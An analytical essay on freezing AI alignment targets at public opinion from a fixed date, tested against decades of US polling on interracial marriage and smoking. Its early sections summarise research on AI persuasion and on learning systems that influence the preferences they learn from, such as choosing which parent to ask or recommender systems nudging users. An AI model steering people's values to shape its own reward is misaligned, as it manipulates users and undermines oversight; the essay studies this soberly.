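# What Freezing Public Values in 1960, 1990 or 2005 Would Have Locked In

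## What it means to freeze public values, and how the past can test it

The share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Gallup counts the change among the largest it has recorded.

The figures are relevant to a proposal about artificial intelligence. Developers of an AI system have to decide what values it should follow when it gives advice or refuses a request, and one natural choice is the public's values. But those values change, and chatbots may now be helping to change them. A values freeze would avoid this problem by fixing the public values that the system must follow as they stood on one date, the freeze date. The obvious date is just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because ChatGPT could not have influenced the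 answers people gave to pollsters before then. Those recorded answers would form the benchmark, and developers would hold later systems to it however public opinion changed afterwards.

A developer who froze public values in 1958 would have held AI to near-universal disapproval of interracial marriage. This is a less clear argument against freezing them in 2022 than it seems, because a standard that keeps changing also has faults.

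### The case for a standard that AI has not touched

There is now fairly good evidence that AI changes people's views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) collects some of it. In a randomised experiment, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. OpenAI's GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about the people it was trying to persuade, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

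That last result makes public values an awkward standard, even though many people would welcome it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that AI systems help form what people come to want. If developers survey the public after years of this and align the next system to the answers, they are partly aligning it to values that earlier AI systems helped form.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this worry for a system that learns its reward function (the rule that scores outcomes as good or bad) from people while already acting on it. The paper compares the system to a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. Banking would give the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The mother will recommend banking and the father will recommend medicine. A child who knows this asks the mother, and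 so determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. The paper's remedy is an "uninfluenceable" learning process, in which the reward function depends only on facts outside the learner's control. A survey taken before the system existed meets that condition about as well as anything could.

The formal objective closest to a freeze is "initial reward", which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose way of judging outcomes changes over time, and ask which version of the person the AI should try to satisfy. Under initial reward, the AI always tries to satisfy the earliest version. It maximises the sum of R₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over every time step t, where s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and R₀ is the person's scoring rule at the start. This is appealing because a system that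 ignores later preferences should have no incentive to tamper with them.

Carroll and colleagues think this intuition is wrong. In their example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI serving his initial wish pushes him into poetry and so makes him averse to it. Although the system can't rewrite a fixed standard, it can still change people. The other flaw is lock-in, where values can no longer change, or change only with great difficulty. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a patient with unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

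Updating has a matching problem, which is probably the best argument for the freeze. Carroll and colleagues note that periodically retraining the system on current preferences may not help, because people whom the system has already changed may restate their changed preferences. They also consider scoring outcomes by the values people would have had without the AI. No pollster can interview the public of a 2026 without chatbots, so a survey from before chatbots is the closest available substitute.

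Even so, a 2022 benchmark excludes the influence of chatbots but not of all AI. Recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on video sites and social media, were in use long before ChatGPT, and Carroll and colleagues find the same incentive to influence users in them.

### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have defended a values freeze in full. In informal online arguments, some people call for locking values in, but they tie this to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and don't mention 2022 or surveys. Published work mostly leans against a freeze. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests periodically asking affected populations for their preferences, by voting or similar means, because social norms change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a method that takes few resources to update a system as values shift. *Position*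 (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations, would reject a benchmark of any date, since it holds that people's actual preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction.

Tomašev and colleagues argue against a freeze, but they make the one real concession. In their mathematical model, anchoring people to their past values generally does harm, but they assume that society is always moving in the right direction. They list this assumption as a limitation and grant that a strong anchor might protect people during a harmful shift, such as an erosion of human rights, which is more or less the case for a freeze.

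*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problems of choosing a target for AI, finding out what people want, and dealing with a target that changes over time. A freeze removes the last problem by declaring the target fixed. It leaves open why public opinion should be the target and whether surveys measure it well.

### Value lock-in as a danger

Before ChatGPT was released, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "value-lock" in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that activists change language in order to change what people notice. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for instance, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write up older incidents. A model that learned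 from text written before such a change keeps the older framing, and so does any product built on it. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

Later the same year, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a paper by DeepMind researchers, included value lock-in in its list of risks. For example, English speakers used to call any unknown doctor "he" and now often say "they", and "queer" went from a slur to a self-description. A model that kept the earlier usage would make such changes harder. The paper also cites a finding that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that newer data fixed this but a larger model did not.

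Both papers describe models going out of date by accident, as time passes after developers collect the text. This looks less likely than it did in 2021, because developers now replace their leading models several times a year. A freeze would bring about the same result on purpose. Weidinger and colleagues allow for that case, writing that a model needs continual updating unless its makers mean it to represent one community at one time.

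Both papers also assume that the changes they describe were improvements. Bender and colleagues call the older understandings "less-inclusive", and Weidinger and colleagues write of "societal progress". They may well be right about their examples, but a view can change without improving. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between kinds of preference change. When people change their preferences because they learned something, the new preferences are better informed. When the change comes from drift, choice or a transforming experience, the later preferences are not more rational than the earlier ones in this sense. Survey percentages alone don't show which kind of change happened.

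### The retrospective test

A retrospective test sets a freeze date in the past and compares the benchmark with later opinion. Versions of this idea already exist, but they don't use surveys. Freedman asks readers to imagine that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded in building it and had aligned their system to the values of their time. People today would find that system repressive, and its wide use would have held them to the old consensus. Freedman also runs a simulation with invented people. The sixteenth-century group is 75% traditionalist, the twentieth-century group is half traditionalist and half liberal, and the twenty-first-century group is 70% progressive. This is a fair way to try out an updating method, but Freedman assumes the drift, so the simulation can't show how far real opinion moved.

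Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, come closer to the historical record. They trained language models on texts dating from 1221 to 2022, with separate models for each of nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of those times. But the models are a century apart, and the texts are books, laws, newspapers and speeches, which reflect the people who got into print. Surveys go back less than a century, but they sample the public at known dates.

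With surveys, the test runs as follows.

1. Pick a freeze date. Dates of 1960, 1990 and 2005 leave roughly 66, 36 and 21 years of later opinion to compare. A date of 2022 leaves four.
2. Collect the questions that pollsters were asking at about that time, dull ones included. A tester who takes only the questions famous for changing will find that everything changed.
3. Record the answers. This is the benchmark.
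4. Follow each question forward through its trend series, meaning answers to the same question asked repeatedly over the years. The wording has to match, because of wording effects: how a pollster phrases a question, or what comes just before it, can shift the answers by itself and pass for a change of opinion.
5. Score each question.

| Score | What happened after the freeze date |
|---|---|
| Majority reversal | Most people are now on the other side |
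| Partial shift | The shares moved by more than survey error, but the same side still has the majority |
| No change | Any movement is within survey error |
| Return | Opinion moved away and later came back |
| Missing question | No survey had asked at the freeze date, so the benchmark has no entry |

A percentage from a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such samples has a margin of a little over 4. Real polls are somewhat less accurate than random samples, so a 5-point difference between two polls is weak evidence that public opinion changed.

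People also change their moral judgments from one day to the next. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in several sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. This is a serious problem for a system that learns from one person's choices, but it matters less for measuring a national trend, because inconsistency at a steady rate affects earlier and later surveys alike.

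The score counts a majority reversal the same way whether people changed their minds or younger generations replaced older ones. Missing questions can also cause problems. A 1960 benchmark would contain nothing on global warming, but a system asked about it would still have to respond, presumably by extrapolating from the most closely related answers it had.

### Keeping the majority or keeping the shares

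There are two ways to record the answers in step 3, and the choice affects what gets frozen. A majority benchmark keeps only the side that most people took on each question, while a distribution benchmark keeps the share of people on every side. In 1958, a majority benchmark would have recorded only that Americans disapproved of interracial marriage. A distribution benchmark would also have recorded the 4% who approved.

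Developers face a similar choice in how a language model picks each word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and developers can have it always take the likeliest one or sample in proportion to the probabilities. Weidinger and colleagues warn that always taking the likeliest word can entrench the most probable view. For whole opinions, distributional pluralism aims to match the spread of views in the population. Freedman lists it among the main approaches to serving people who disagree.

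The distribution benchmark is the better record because it registers partial shifts in opinion. It distinguishes the 4% approval of 1958 from the 20% that Gallup found in 1968, while a majority benchmark records the same result for both. But a distribution benchmark from 1958 is still 90 points below the 2021 figure.

Much of the advantage also disappears when the system has to give a single answer. In Freedman's method, the AI drafts several answers, a jury of small models (each standing for one person's preferences) ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. If 100 jurors matched the proportions of 1958 and had to choose between an answer that accepts an interracial marriage and one that does not, at most 4 would vote to accept, and they would lose every time. The minority view would appear in the system's answers only if the system reported the range of opinion without taking a side,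 or varied its answers to match the shares. Varying the answers would mean approving of about one interracial couple in 25, which would be hard to justify as a policy. The choice of benchmark matters most where opinion is close to evenly split, and little where nearly everyone agreed.

### Why the evidence is mostly American

The test requires pollsters to have asked the same public the same question for decades. American pollsters started early, and Gallup's series on interracial marriage spans 63 years. The General Social Survey, an academic survey of American adults, has run since 1972. The World Values Survey, which covers many countries, began only in 1981, so it can help with a 1990 benchmark but not a 1960 one.

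Other publics may have moved later, less, or in the opposite direction, so a count of American reversals gives no rate for the world. The choice of questions also reflects American history. Pollsters asked about marriage between Black and white people, whereas pollsters elsewhere would have asked about caste, sect or language. Bender and colleagues make the same complaint about checks for bias in AI, which generally start from the categories that US law protects, although the categories that matter differ between cultures. One clear American case is still enough to show that a benchmark of public values may end up opposed to the views of nearly everyone, but American data can't determine which public should supply the benchmark for a system that people use in every country.

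## A benchmark set in 1960: interracial marriage

A developer who froze public values in 1960 would have had to rely on Gallup's first survey on interracial marriage. In that survey, from late September 1958, 94% of Americans disapproved. By July 2021, when Gallup last asked, disapproval had fallen to 4%.

| Year | Approve | Disapprove | White adults approving | Black adults approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
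| 1958 | 4% | 94% | 4% | no figure |
| 1968 | 20% | 73% | 17% | 56% |
| 1972 | 29% | 60% | 25% | 61% |
| 1978 | 36% | 54% | 33% | 66% |
| 1983 | 43% | 50% | 38% | 71% |
| 1991 | 48% | 42% | 44% | 70% |
| 1997 | 64% | 27% | 61% | 77% |
| 2013 | 87% | 11% | 84% | 96% |
| 2021 | 94% | 4% | 93% | 96% (all non-white adults) |

The wording of the question changed along with the accepted terms for Black people. Joseph Carroll's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Gallup, 2007) lists the versions in a note to its trend table. In 1958 interviewers asked whether people approved or disapproved of marriage "between white and colored people". From 1968 to 1978 they asked about "whites and non-whites", and from 1983 about "blacks and whites". (The article's text also gives "whites and non-whites" for 1958, but the note is more likely to be right because it distinguishes the two versions.)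 "Non-whites" includes Asian and Native Americans, so some people may have had different couples in mind in 1978 than in 1983. That could account for a few points of the rise between those years, but not for the overall rise of 90 points. Approval also rose a long way while the wording stayed the same, from 20% to 36% under the second version and from 43% to 87% under the third.

Krysan and Moberg (2016) caution in *Trends in Racial Attitudes* that some of the change may be in what people think they ought to tell an interviewer. YouGov, which polls online, found 17% of Americans opposed to interracial marriage in March 2018, while only 11% had told Gallup's telephone interviewers in 2013 that they disapproved. So the 94% approval in 2021 may be somewhat too high. The same pressure presumably worked the other way in 1958, when the few who approved had reason to keep quiet. But as Krysan and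 Moberg point out, a change in what people will say to a stranger is itself a change in racial norms. Those norms are a large part of what a developer would be trying to record.

### What a 1990 benchmark would have contained

Freezing values in 1990 would still not have captured majority approval of interracial marriage. Gallup's latest figures at the time were from 1983, when 43% approved and 50% disapproved. Its next survey, in June 1991, found 48% approving and 42% disapproving, but that lead is about as large as the margin of error for a lead in a sample of 1,000. A majority benchmark would have recorded disapproval or approval depending on which survey the developer used, while a distribution benchmark would have recorded a divided public either way.

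The lead in 1991 also depended on Black respondents, who approved by 70% to 19%, while white adults were split, with 44% approving and 45% disapproving. Interracial dating was no more widely accepted than interracial marriage. PRB's *Most Americans Marry Within Their Race* (2010) reports that in 1987, 48% of Americans thought it was fine for Black and white people to date each other.

In Gallup's 1991 figures, approval was 64% among adults under 30, 56% among those aged 30 to 49, and 27% among those 50 and over. It was 60% in the West and 33% in the South. A 1990 benchmark based on younger adults or Westerners would have included the view that nearly everyone later came to hold, but one based on Southerners would have included the opposite.

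By 2021 these differences had almost disappeared. Even among people aged 50 and over, 91% approved. Most of them had been under 50 in 1991, when around 60% of people under 50 approved. Many of them must have changed their minds, so generational replacement can't be the whole explanation.

### Disapproval and support for a ban

In the 1960s, roughly a quarter of Americans seem to have disapproved of marriage between Black and white people without wanting it to be a crime. According to Gallup's *Americans Slow to Back Interracial Marriage*, 48% approved of laws making such marriages a crime in January 1965, and 46% disapproved. Three years later, 73% disapproved of the marriages themselves.

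The first survey answers about the law appear to date from 1963, when 38% of white Americans opposed laws against intermarriage, according to HumanProgress' *Declining Racist Attitudes*. The other 62% supported such laws or had no opinion. That share is higher than Gallup's 48% for the whole public in 1965, perhaps partly because Gallup's question used the word "crime".

Both surveys came too late for a freeze in 1960, so the benchmark would not have included a question on whether to ban these marriages. A system asked about a ban would presumably have extrapolated from the 94% who disapproved of the marriages, and would have overstated public support for a ban by 30 points or more, even in 1960.

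Support for bans also shrank well before disapproval did. LSE's *Most Americans are now opposed to laws against interracial marriage* (2015) reports that support fell from 36% in 1972, when 60% disapproved of interracial marriage, to under 10% in 2002. In 1990, one in five white Americans still supported a ban, according to Bobo's *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* (2001).

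The exact figure depends heavily on whether the question uses "forbid" or "allow." In 1989 the General Social Survey put each version to a separate group of just under 500 people. Its counts imply that 18% said the law should forbid marriage between Black and white people (*forbdmar* in the codebook), and that 30% said the law should not allow it (*allowmar*). Forbidding a marriage and not allowing it are legally the same, so the wording probably explains almost all of the 12-point difference. A developer freezing values in 1990 could have recorded either number in good faith.

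### Loving v. Virginia

In 1960 the law in much of the country matched the disapproval in Gallup's survey. Gallup counted 19 states, including the whole of the South, that banned marriage between Black and white people in January 1965. States had been repealing such bans since the Second World War, so at least 19 had them in 1960. Loving Day's *How did U.S. laws change?* lists arrest, prison and fines as penalties. States could also refuse a couple a licence or declare their marriage void.

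The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the bans in Loving v. Virginia in June 1967. It held that they violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which dates from 1868 and guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. The Court said that individuals had the right to choose whether to marry someone of another race, and that states could not interfere.

Most Americans disapproved of the marriages that the court had just protected. It took until 1997, 30 years after the ruling, for Gallup to find a majority who approved. (Gallup didn't ask between 1958 and 1968, so its series can't show whether the ruling itself changed anyone's mind.)

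The Supreme Court defied public opinion less than is often claimed when it struck down laws against interracial marriage in 1967. Most Americans disapproved of these marriages, but they were about evenly split on whether states should be able to outlaw them, which was the question before the Court. In Gallup's 1965 survey, 72% of Southern whites approved of the laws, while white respondents outside the South disapproved by 52% to 42%.

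### Mississippi's vote in 1987

Loving v. Virginia made the bans unenforceable but didn't repeal them. Twenty years later Mississippi's constitution still contained Section 263, which prohibited a white person from marrying anyone with "one-eighth or more Negro blood". The state's voters deleted it in November 1987 by 264,064 votes to 246,135, or 51.76% to 48.24%, but 44 of the 82 counties voted to keep the ban.

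This vote is better evidence of opinion than a poll in some ways, because half a million people took part in secret, with no interviewer to impress. But the amendment was one of ten on the ballot and would change nobody's legal position. Some people may have voted against it because they disliked amending the constitution, and some of its supporters argued mainly that repeal would be good for the state's image. The result still fits the surveys fairly well. If only 33% of Southerners approved of interracial marriage in 1991, many of the Mississippians who voted to delete the ban probably disapproved of such marriages.

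South Carolina and Alabama kept their bans longer than Mississippi, deleting them in 1998 and 2000. Baars (2009) notes in *Marriage in Black and White* that more than 40% of voters in some South Carolina counties wanted to keep the ban. In November 2011, Public Policy Polling found that 23% of likely voters in Mississippi still thought interracial marriage should be illegal and another 17% weren't sure.

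### Rights that majorities can't remove

In the United States, public opinion alone has never determined who may marry. The Constitution prevents majorities from deciding some matters, and a benchmark made of survey answers omits that protection. This is a serious flaw in holding AI to public values, whatever year they are frozen.

One way to fill this gap is to add the law to the benchmark. If the developer had frozen the law along with opinion in 1960, the system would have kept treating interracial marriages as crimes in at least 19 states. If the system had followed the law as it changed, it would have told an interracial couple in Virginia in 1968 that they could legally marry but advised them not to. Many Americans held both views at the time, but this would still have been a bad basis for advising couples, particularly in the decades that followed.

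Another way is to freeze constitutional rights and let them override the surveys. But the Fourteenth Amendment had the same wording in 1960 as in 1967, and only the judges' interpretation had changed. A system holding to the text would have needed some method of interpreting it. If it had used the 1960 public's understanding of equal protection, it might well have upheld the bans.

Public opinion contains a similar conflict. Smith and Sheatsley (1984), in *American Attitudes toward Race Relations*, recall that in the 1940s the economist Gunnar Myrdal argued that Americans' treatment of Black Americans contradicted their belief that all men are created equal. Suppose a 1960 benchmark had included both the general belief in equality and the specific disapproval of interracial marriage. A supporter of a values freeze could say that the general belief should take priority, so the system should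 have accepted these marriages.

That reply is reasonable, and probably the best one for this case, but it means the surveys no longer settle the matter. Somebody has to decide which recorded values outrank the others, and most white Americans in 1960 evidently ranked them differently.

### Whose values the average recorded

Gallup reports that 4% of all Americans approved of Black-white marriage in 1958, but this is more likely the share of white Americans who approved. The published figures for the whole public and for white adults are identical that year, and there is no figure for Black adults. Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) dates its first reliable estimates for each group to 1968. According to an earlier Gallup report, that was the year it began asking Black adults the question.

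Arithmetic also suggests that the 1958 figure left Black Americans out. *Trends in White Attitudes toward Negroes* (Schwartz, 1967) notes that non-white people made up about 10% of most national samples. If that was true of the 1958 sample, no more than about 14% of non-white respondents could have approved, even allowing for rounding. Black approval would then have had to rise by more than 40 points to reach 56% in 1968, yet it rose by only 10 points in the following decade.

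Including Black adults would have made little difference to the average. If 56% of them had approved in 1958, as they did ten years later, the national figure would have been about 9% instead of 4%. Schwartz found that on questions about race, results for whole samples and for white respondents alone differed by no more than two points. Even a better sample would have given Black Americans only about a tenth of the weight in a national average, although one partner in every marriage between a Black person and a white person is Black.

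A benchmark that recorded each group's answers separately would have looked quite different. Most Black adults have approved of interracial marriage in every survey since Gallup first reported their views, so their majority view did not reverse after 1968. In 1965, nearly three in ten Black Southerners and one in seven Black people elsewhere did favour making these marriages a crime. But Black Americans were consistently less opposed than white Americans, and Bobo suggests that this was because they saw the restrictions as part of a system of racial oppression.

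The record of Black opinion is thin because researchers mostly didn't ask for it. Smith and Sheatsley describe the first national survey on race, carried out in 1942 by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), which later ran the General Social Survey, as a survey of white attitudes. Many of the questions, such as whether it would matter if a Black family of the same income moved onto the block, made sense only for white respondents. Baars found that the General Social Survey asked white women about laws against intermarriage from 1972 but didn't ask Black women until 1980. By then, 31.6% of white women and 18.9% of Black women supported such laws.

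The answers that researchers did collect from Black Americans may understate their support for interracial marriage. Krysan and Moberg report that white interviewers conducted most of the interviews in many large national surveys, and that Black respondents tended to give them more conservative answers on some racial questions.

Surveys were still better than the other records of public values from that time. Election results and statutes in the South came from an electorate that excluded most Black citizens. In a 1965 speech that Gallup quotes in an article on voting rights, the president described how local officials turned away Black people trying to register on invented grounds or gave them tests that nobody could pass. A pollster could have interviewed people whom the state kept from voting.

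The choice of country also mattered. In 1968 Gallup asked people in 13 countries about marriage between whites and non-whites. In the United States 72% disapproved, compared with 21% in Sweden, 23% in the Netherlands and 25% in France. Opponents also outnumbered supporters in Canada, Great Britain and West Germany, but by much less than in the United States. The question was more hypothetical for Swedes, few of whom had non-white neighbours, so the comparison probably overstates their tolerance. Still, a developer who had frozen Swedish opinion in 1968 would have avoided most of the error of freezing American opinion, without having to predict the future.

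## A benchmark set in 1960: smoking

Americans turned against cigarettes during the same decades in which researchers were finding out what smoking does to people. This makes smoking different from interracial marriage, because no discovery about marriage explains why Americans came to accept interracial couples. Part of the shift on smoking was a change in factual belief, and part may have been a change in values. A developer might be able to separate the two by fixing the values of 1960 and letting the system keep learning about cancer.

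The share of American adults who smoke cigarettes also fell, from 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, according to official figures reported by Fortune (2026). Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, gives Gallup's own figure as 11% and reports that 17% smoke marijuana, which ties the record high, so Americans haven't turned against smoking in general.

### The belief that smoking causes lung cancer

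In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that cigarette smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In the same survey, 83% had recently heard or read that it might be, so most of those who did not call it a cause must have known of the claim. By June, 90% had heard or read the claim, but still only 39% believed it.

| Date of survey | Smoking is a cause | Smoking is not a cause |
|---|---|---|
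| January 1954 | 41% | 31% |
| June 1957 | 50% | 24% |
| July 1958 | 44% | 30% |
| May 1960 | 50% | 28% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 22% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% |
| April 1972 | 70% | 13% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 11% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 4% |
| September 1999 | 92% | 6% |

Most of these figures come from a trend table Gallup published in 1999. The 1963 and 1964 figures come from Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*. Small changes in the series don't mean much, since published versions of Gallup's 1969 result range from 64% to 70%.

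Two reports seem to have changed public opinion. The American Cancer Society published the first in 1957, and 77% of Americans had heard of it, which George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals". *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* (Blizzard, 2004) links the report to the rise in belief to 50%. But Gallup hadn't asked the question for three years, so some of that rise may have come before the report. A year later, belief had slipped to 44%.

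The second report, from 1964, had a clearer effect. A committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, reviewed the research and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Belief rose by 9 points between July 1963 and March 1964. Even if each report caused the entire rise around it, the two account for only about 20 of the roughly 50 points gained by 1999. The rest came gradually, over years when Congress required warning labels and cigarette advertisements disappeared from television.

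Smokers were slower to accept the finding. In late 1964, 53% of them thought smoking was definitely or probably a major cause of lung cancer, compared with 75% of nonsmokers, according to *Trends in Public Beliefs, Attitudes, and Opinions About Smoking*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report. About two in five adults smoked at the time, so survey answers to this factual question partly reflected what smokers preferred to believe.

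### From smoking sections to bans

Gallup began asking about smoking in restaurants in 1987, offering three choices: a total ban, separate areas for smokers, or no restrictions. That year, 17% chose a ban. That share rose to 30% in 1990 and 47% in November 2000, according to Gallup's *Smoking in Restaurants Frowned on by Many Americans*. Moore (2005), in *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places*, found the first majority for a ban, at 54%. Support had reached 59% by 2010, according to Gallup's *Americans Want Smoking Off the Menu at Restaurants* (2010).

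The fall in smoking explains little of this rise. Smokers fell from 30% of adults in 1987 to 22% in 2010. In 2000, support for a restaurant ban was 28 points higher among nonsmokers than among smokers, so an 8-point fall in the share of adults who smoke would account for only about 2 points of the 42-point rise in national support. Smokers also changed their minds, with 7% favouring a restaurant ban in 1987 and 31% in 2005.

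The shift didn't follow the usual political lines either. In 2005, 62% of Republicans wanted to ban smoking in restaurants, compared with 53% of Democrats, and Republican support had risen by 15 points in two years. Weekly churchgoers were more in favour of a ban than people who rarely went to church.

Support for outlawing smoking altogether stayed low, at 14% in 1990, 16% in 2005 and 19% in 2011. About 30% supported banning the sale of cigarettes in 1964, and 20% did in 1981. The wording of the sales question changed too much to prove a decline, but support clearly didn't grow as people learned how dangerous cigarettes were.

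### What each benchmark would have held

| Question | 1960 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking is a cause of lung cancer | 50% | 94% | 92% (from 1999) |
| Smoking is a cause of heart disease | 34% | 85% | 80% (from 1999) |
| Other people's smoke is harmful | missing question | 73% or 81%, depending on the survey | 84% |
| Ban smoking in restaurants | missing question | 30% | 54% |
| Ban smoking in workplaces | missing question | 25% | 41% |
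| Outlaw smoking altogether | missing question | 14% | 16% |

A 1960 benchmark would have been less wrong about lung cancer than one might expect. Exactly half the public believed smoking was linked to lung cancer, almost twice as many as denied it. On heart disease, the most common answer was wrong, with 38% saying smoking was not a cause and 34% saying it was.

The 1960 benchmark would have contained almost nothing about smoking policy. The earliest policy questions in the Surgeon General's 1989 review date from 1964, when 52% of adults agreed that smoking should be allowed in fewer places. A system built in 1960 would have had to guess whether a restaurant should ban smoking, using little more than the public's smoking habits and its uncertainty about the health risks.

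A 1990 benchmark would have recorded a clear preference for smoking sections in restaurants, which 66% chose. By 2005, a majority favoured a ban instead, and a benchmark set that year would only just have captured the change. In 2003, 45% had favoured a ban and 52% had favoured separate areas, so a developer who froze values then would have recorded the opposite answer.

### Majorities that depended on the question

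In 1987 a developer could have found either a majority or a small minority in favour of banning smoking in public, depending on the poll. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported a Gallup poll in which 55% favoured "a complete ban on smoking in all public places" and 43% opposed it. A Harris poll the same year asked whether the law should prohibit smoking in public places, require separate sections, or leave the matter alone. Only 23% chose prohibition, and 61% chose separate sections.

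Gallup's own surveys conflict in the same way. A smoking ban in all public places would cover restaurants, yet only 17% chose to ban it in restaurants when Gallup offered smoking areas as an alternative. More than a third of the public apparently supported a complete ban only when Gallup didn't offer a compromise.

The comparison over time is even more misleading. In 2001 Gallup found 39% in favour of making smoking illegal in all public places, which looks like a fall of 16 points from the 55% in 1987. But support for a restaurant ban rose from 17% to 44% over the same years, on a question that didn't change. The word "illegal" may have put some people off. Gallup's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Supports Public Smoking Ban* (2011) reported 59% support on the 2001 question, which was the first majority for that question but not the first for a public ban. It also warned that offering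 separate areas as an option might have produced a different result.

Organisations with an interest in the answer can exploit this. In 1986 the Michigan branches of the lung and heart associations found that 82% of adults favoured restrictions on smoking in public places. Two months later the state's tobacco distributors found that 82% thought the legislature should refrain from passing more such restrictions. Michigan's health department attributed the difference to the wording and the survey methods.

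A benchmark therefore needs to keep the question and the answer choices along with the percentages. Somebody still has to decide which version of the question to use. The three-way question seems better, because smoking sections were a real option at the time and most people preferred them.

### Thirty years of smoking norms

Strong and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger record in *Social norms and the decline in US cigarette smoking*. They used answers that 1.5 million people in all 50 states gave between 1992 and 2022 to the Tobacco Use Supplement, a set of questions attached to a federal household survey. Interviewers asked whether smoking should be allowed in hospitals, workplaces, restaurants, shopping malls, bars, playgrounds and casinos. The researchers combined the answers into one scale called Willingness to Restrict Smoking.

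A combined scale helps because interviewers didn't ask about the same places every year, which would leave gaps in a trend series for any one place. According to UC San Diego, where Strong is a professor, the scale stayed reliable as the questions and settings changed. Support for smoke-free places rose steadily over the 30 years, especially for indoor public spaces.

States with more support for restrictions also had lower smoking rates. The researchers think this supports campaigns that try to reduce smoking by changing social norms. Lower smoking rates could also increase support for restrictions, since a state with fewer smokers has fewer people with a reason to oppose them.

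Hospitals and playgrounds drew the strongest support. Playgrounds are mostly outdoors, where smoke disperses, so respondents were probably considering more than the health risk. Some may not want children to see adults smoking.

Smokers' views moved less consistently. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* analyses surveys of 23,831 daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 83% in 2002 to 87% in 2006–2007, then fell to 78% by 2013–2015. The share with a negative opinion of smoking fell from 54% in 2002 to 49% in 2010–2011. This fall may have happened without many individuals changing their minds, because smokers who dislike the habit are probably more likely to quit, leaving more contented smokers in later surveys.

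### Fixing values while facts update

A supporter of a values freeze can reply that the system should follow the public's old values but take its facts from current research. This works well for health advice. Duch and colleagues cite a 1939 Gallup survey in which 76% of Americans picked cancer from a list of four diseases as the one they would most hate to have. A system that combined this fear with the findings of the 1964 report would have warned people not to smoke, without waiting for the other half of the public to accept the link with lung cancer.

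The facts would have to come from research, not from new surveys of what people believe. Otherwise chatbots that changed people's beliefs would also change the standard, which the freeze is supposed to prevent. The system would also need a way to judge disputed evidence. The 1957 report was controversial when it came out, and the 1964 committee still thought the evidence was too weak to show that smoking caused heart disease, although later research showed that it does.

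The low support for outlawing cigarettes also fits the reply. Nearly everyone came to believe that smoking causes cancer, yet fewer than one in five wanted to make it illegal. Most Americans apparently still thought that adults should be free to risk their own health, even after learning how large the risk was.

Restaurant bans are a harder case because they restrict smokers' liberty to give other people clean air. Suppose a person supports a ban when p × h is greater than ℓ, where p is how likely they think it is that smoke harms people nearby, h is the weight they give that harm, and ℓ is the weight they give the smoker's liberty. A values freeze fixes h and ℓ, but research can still change p. If new facts explained the whole shift in support for bans, support should have risen when p rose and stayed level when p stayed level.

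The timing doesn't fit this very well. The share of Americans who thought smoking endangered nonsmokers rose from 52% in 1976 to 68% in 1984, and reached 81% on a similar question in 1987, but support for a total ban in restaurants stayed at around 20% over that period. Between 2002 and 2010, the share who thought secondhand smoke was very harmful hardly changed (56% and 55%), but support for a restaurant ban rose from 45% in 2003 to 59% in 2010. Gallup doubted that health worries explained the later rise, and Moore thought opinion was probably moving along with new smoke-free laws.

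Support for smoking bans also varied by place. In 2005, 54% would have banned smoking in restaurants, 41% in workplaces, 34% in hotels and 29% in bars, though smoke is no safer in a bar than in a restaurant. Many people presumably thought that customers who choose a bar have accepted the smoke, or that smoking is part of what bars are for. Those are judgments about how far a smoker's liberty should extend, and research on lung disease can't settle them.

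Still, the later rise in support doesn't prove that values changed. People may have taken years to apply old values to what they had learned. In a 1987 survey for the American Medical Association, 76% said nonsmokers' right to a smoke-free environment was more important than smokers' right to smoke anywhere, and 10% said the reverse. Most of the public already gave priority to clean air but thought smoking sections were enough to protect it. If people later learned that smoke drifts between sections, or that restaurants could manage without smokers, they could have come to support a ban without changing their values.

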